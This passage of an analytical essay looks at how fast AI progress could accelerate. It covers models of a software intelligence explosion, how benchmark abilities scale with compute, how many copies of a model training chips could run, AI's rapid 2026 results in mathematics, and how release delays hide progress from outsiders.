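The figure of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour, that figure falls to 0.52 and the estimate of capability returns falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

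### What 49% means

Tadepalli tested how much these uncertainties matter by drawing values for all the inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

In 95% of the draws, the efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability returns were between 0.60 and 8.22. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. No draw produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth. Under Tadepalli's central estimates, lowering the efficiency returns by 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

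The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Different weights on the four efficiency estimates would change it. Some inputs also come from different periods. For instance, the staff growth data start in late 2022, while the data on the cost of running models cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

More importantly, the result holds only within the model, where compute is used only to run AI researchers. Shortages of compute for training or experiments therefore cannot stop an explosion in the model. These shortages may be the most serious obstacles when chips are scarce, so leaving them out makes 49% too high. But Tadepalli also leaves out full automation of research, and he treats AI with better judgment than any human researcher only as more efficient. Both choices could make an explosion look less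 likely than it is.

### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress was already feeding on itself. They measured models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, doubling training compute has raised the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

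They also assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. For progress to accelerate, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort. Each point must then make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

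Even 9% is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor if experiments still take as long. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over 16 points.

But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has been rising. If the fourfold gain is right and the first eight points made staff only 1.2 times as productive, the next eight would have made them 3.3 times as productive, or 15% a point. So the latest models may have reached the threshold even though the average is below it.

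The threshold also depends on how fast software is improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses for all stages of training, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, as Cunningham and colleagues report for small training runs, the threshold rises to 42%. As in Tadepalli's model, the answer depends mostly on a number that outsiders cannot measure well.

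### How much research AI does now

More direct evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Cunningham and colleagues find that, in these reports, AI usually beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise something but solves few complex debugging problems. This counts against Tadepalli's assumption that a model can do every task up to a certain length, because the kind of task evidently matters too.

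Other measures show AI taking on more research, though none captures the effect on overall progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

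### Temporary spurts

Progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down, for example, if AI improves some algorithms much faster than others. Training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI might be able to improve only one of them.

| Efficiency gain in the process AI can improve | Overall gain |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold |
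| 100-fold | 1.98-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold |

Most of the benefit comes early. After that, the process that AI can't improve uses nearly all the compute, and progress would pick up again only if AI learned to improve that process too.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking its results takes little compute, such as in making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models, where each test takes a lot of compute. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, further work can at most double its speed.

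AI might also get much better at research whose results it can check automatically without getting much better at other work. Algorithms would then improve ever faster, but most of the economy would change little at first. This would not be a takeoff in the sense used here unless the progress spread to other abilities, for instance because AI discovered a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

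### Picking the easy apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot soon picks all the apples it can reach, and a second robot of the same height adds little.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, estimates from a "very loose reading of the evidence" that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional work before they needed a stronger model or better tools. Each new generation of models should therefore bring a one-time jump. If a new generation came out every four months and each added one month's work, one person working on the problem would make five months of progress in four.

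METR tested agents in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It interviewed people who had contributed improvements and estimated that each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after the first few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so other agents or problems might give different results.

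The apple-picking model conflicts with one of Tadepalli's main results. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is usually what limits an explosion, so running more AI researchers on the same chips helps. If agents run out of ideas as quickly as they did in METR's test, extra copies add little, and developers instead need more capable models, many of which require new training runs that take chips and time. Scarce chips would then restrain an explosion more than they do in Tadepalli's model.

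Stronger AI systems can find software improvements that weaker ones can't, and a system that helps build its own successor might lead to those improvements sooner each time. The apple-picking model therefore does not rule out an explosion, but it implies that progress would come in steps, with pauses while developers train the next system.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Nobody knows how far software is from the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. The table shows how much that distance would matter if the first doubling of software efficiency took one month and *r* stayed constant until software reached the limit. It also gives the time the same gain would take at the usual 7.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

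| Total software gain possible | Time at the usual pace | Time if *r* = 0.83 | Time if *r* = 1.2 | Time if *r* = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.3 years | 10 months | 4.9 months | 3.2 months |
| 10,000-fold | 4.6 years | 3.1 years | 7.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 million-fold | 6.9 years | 8.7 years | 8.2 months | 3.6 months |

If *r* is above one, the size of the explosion depends mainly on the limit to software improvement. At an *r* of 1.2, software takes only about three months longer to improve a million-fold than to improve a hundredfold. If *r* is below one, a distant limit hardly matters, because progress slows down long before software reaches it. Even then, AI could make more than two years of normal progress in ten months.

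*r* would probably fall as software approached the limit, so the last gains would take longer than in the table. A shortage of experiments could also slow progress from the start. A roughly 30-fold cap on the speed of research, as in Forethought's example, would allow one large jump, followed by a slowdown.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that software gains would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, three years of progress multiplies it by 420, and ten years multiplies it by more than 500 million.

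They estimated the limit by interviewing people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the answers. In the discussion of the paper, one author called these figures especially speculative and agreed that it was fair to want a much wider range, which would make very large explosions more likely.

### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI that can build its successor does not cause an explosion if each successor is harder to build than the last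 and *r* is below one.

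## Whether steady growth in compute gives steady growth in abilities

Effective compute could grow steadily while AI abilities grew in jumps. The case for a smooth takeoff assumes that each doubling of effective compute produces about the same gain in ability. This has been roughly true of the average over many tests, but progress on particular tasks has been much less even.

### A single scale for ability

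Any one benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

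score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty.

The method uses no data on training compute, so it doesn't assume any particular relationship between compute and ability. Ability still rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times more compute added about 0.39 units of ability on average. For comparison, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units.

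The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it contributed about 0.25 units of that, and better software contributed about 0.30. We can use these figures to estimate roughly what a supply limit would do if software kept improving at the same rate. Ho and colleagues also found that each extra unit makes METR's time horizon about 40 times longer.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in ability | Yearly growth in time horizon |
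|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 0.55 units | 7.6-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 0.45 units | 5.3-fold |
| None | 0.30 units | 3.0-fold |

On these figures, slower growth in compute moderately slows the growth in abilities and causes no jumps, which is consistent with the smooth view. But the gain in abilities at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

The pace of improvement has also changed before. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. They link the faster pace to models that reason at length before answering, although the first of these came out several months after the change. Growth in chip sales was slowing by then, but chips bought in the rush of 2023 may have contributed to the faster pace.

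An average over 38 benchmarks can also hide sudden changes in particular abilities. When a benchmark's questions are similarly hard, α is large, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Going from 10% to 90% correct takes 4.4 / α units of ability. At the usual pace, that takes two years if α is 4 and one year if α is 8.

### Tasks that need many steps

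Some tasks fail if any one of their steps fails. If a task has *n* steps and the chance of a mistake at each step is *e*, the chance of success is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

The table shows what happens as the error rate halves again and again.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 8% |
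| 0.125% | 99% | 29% |
| 0.063% | 99% | 54% |
| 0.031% | 99.7% | 73% |

Between the second row and the fifth, success on the short task rises only from 95% to 99%, so progress seems to be ending. But over the same rows, the long task goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than half the time. If the error rate halved every six months, this would take a year and a half. People could see the change coming if they tracked the error rate, but they would see almost nothing until late if they counted only finished long tasks.

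Real AI agents can find and correct some of their mistakes, so their success rates need not rise this steeply. They can also retry a task. If a computer can check each result, a system that succeeds 0.7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A developer can therefore get a result earlier by using more inference compute, without training a better model or buying more chips.

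### Copying a finished model

To estimate how many copies of a new model its training chips could run, suppose that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips then perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A language model needs about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to write each token. A copy of a trillion-parameter model writing 20 tokens a second therefore needs 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, and the number of copies is

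5.8 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.4 million

The real number would be lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they did useful calculations at a quarter of their rate in training, they could run about 360,000 copies.

The table shows how the number could grow with more chips, or with running costs that fall threefold a year, a rate close to the estimates for open models. The table ignores losses.

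| | When training ends | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chips, no efficiency gains | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| Chips growing 2.5-fold a year, no efficiency gains | 1.4 million | 3.6 million | 9 million |
| Fixed chips, threefold yearly efficiency gains | 1.4 million | 4.3 million | 13 million |
| Both | 1.4 million | 11 million | 81 million |

The sudden arrival of 1.4 million artificial workers matters less if a slightly weaker model was already doing the same work. Suppose the developer's previous training run used 2.5 times less compute. Under the usual scaling rule, its model would be about 1.6 times smaller, and the same chips could run 2.3 million copies of it. The developer would be replacing 2.3 million workers with 1.4 million better ones. Copying causes a large jump only when the new model can do important work that the old one could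 not do at all, as may happen with long tasks.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are a good test of whether scarce chips prevent sudden progress. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, when the earlier record was four in a year. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno \| Phil \| oSoph, 2026) reports from the same analysis that those six months brought roughly 25 years of ordinary progress. Of the 95 problems in the top 300 that were resolved in 2026, people working without AI solved seven.

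This is sudden progress by the definition used here. Chips stayed scarce during those six months, and at recent growth rates the world's stock of AI computing power would have grown only about 1.6-fold.

AI had nonetheless passed through lower levels first. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By the end of 2025, AI was solving extremely hard problems written for top experts.

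Even the Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages. It states that certain zeros of the zeta function, which determine how prime numbers are spaced, all lie on one line in the middle of a strip. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no zeros lie in the outer quarter of the strip. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude models, proved the full hypothesis on November 20, so mathematicians had only 45 days to study the intermediate result before the full proof.

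### Better models, more computing or more attention

The October release suggests that better models account for much of the change. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than general proofs.

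Most of these results took little compute. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that they came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.04% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so a shortage of chips could hardly have stopped a leading developer from making these attempts.

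An earlier project had solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem (MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*). Its costs were similar to those of the later work but its success rate was much lower, which also suggests that the models improved. But the two lists of problems differ in difficulty, and the earlier project may have counted its costs differently.

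A model can improve without a sudden leap in ability. Mathematicians have already solved the problems they found easy, so a list of famous open problems starts near the limit of what people can do. AI may go from solving almost none of them to solving many as it moves from a little below that limit to a little above it. If α for such a list were 8, the share that AI could solve would rise from 1% to 9% in about six months at the usual pace of 0.55 units a year. Nobody has measured α for open problems, and if it were 4, the same rise would take a year.

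More inference compute mattered most for the hardest problems. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars, thousands of times the cost of a typical October result. OpenAI has also said its result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

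Yet 10,000 agents are less than 1% of the 1.4 million copies in the earlier example. A developer can assign that many agents to one problem within days, using chips it already has. If progress in some field depends on a few hard results, concentrating agents in this way could make that progress sudden, even when the total supply of chips grows slowly.

Some of the rise in solved problems, especially obscure ones, is due to more people paying attention to them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a growing audience for a website of Erdős problems helped move 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too unreliable began to try it after the 2025 Olympiad. Volunteers and their AI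 agents later solved about 2,000 smaller problems in a few weeks through a site called Left to Solve.

Attention is a weaker explanation for the 100 most-discussed problems, because people had worked on many of them for decades. But few people had given AI thousands of famous problems at once. Models that existed months earlier may have been able to find some of the solutions released in October, but nobody had asked them to.

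The success rate of those earlier models is hard to establish. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade, but Willison (2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many attempts had failed. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the problems it tried. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens would cost roughly $2,000 in total, while Willison reads the figure as the cost of each solution.

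Running several generations of models on the same 4,000 problems, with the same three hours for each, would show how much of the improvement came from better models. Giving one of those models much more time would show how much came from inference.

### One field or many

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and Cunningham and colleagues say a narrow acceleration could occur in much of the field. Models' mathematical ability has not always matched their general ability. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of benchmark scores which found that models, especially Claude models, were often strong at coding but weak at mathematics and vision.

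The search for security flaws in software is a useful comparison because people can often test whether a flaw is real. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of flaws have risen quickly, but reports of more severe flaws have accelerated less. The number of flaws known to have been used by attackers has grown much more slowly. AI may therefore be increasing the number of discoveries faster than their practical importance.

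Effects on the wider economy have been smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey is weak evidence of what the best current models could do, because most of that period predates them and companies are slow to change how they work. But no one has shown a gain outside mathematics comparable to 25 years of progress in six months.

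The mathematics results are therefore better evidence of a jump in one field than of a general jump in ability. They still weaken the case for a smooth takeoff, because AI's mathematical ability rose abruptly while hardware grew at about its usual pace. They would weaken it further if AI research turned out to resemble mathematics, but much of AI research depends on slow experiments.

### What outsiders can see

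The year's results in mathematics probably looked more sudden to outsiders than to the companies' own staff. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said they had thought the zeta function result was "complete science fiction". OpenAI's staff had presumably watched the model improve for some time before publishing anything.

Many of the year's best-known results came from models the public could not use. OpenAI found its ten August solutions with an early version of Astra, before its release. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model, which OpenAI called "significantly more capable" than the newly released GPT-6 Astra, according to ClawBeat. The October results also came from an unreleased model, and Alpöge used internal versions of Claude.

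Releasing every model three months after finishing it delays the progress the public sees, but doesn't by itself make that progress look sudden. If a company instead released nothing for a year and then released its best model, the time horizon of its public models would become 7.6 times longer in a day, at the usual pace of progress.

The same release delay also hides more progress when progress speeds up. In the earlier example of research with a 32-fold speed limit, AI makes about two years of progress, measured at the old pace, in three months. A company that kept its usual three-month delay would then be about two years ahead of its public models.

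Public benchmarks would give only a late warning. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. Outsiders who could test only released models would wait another three months for the models to come out. By then, most of the jump in the example would be over.
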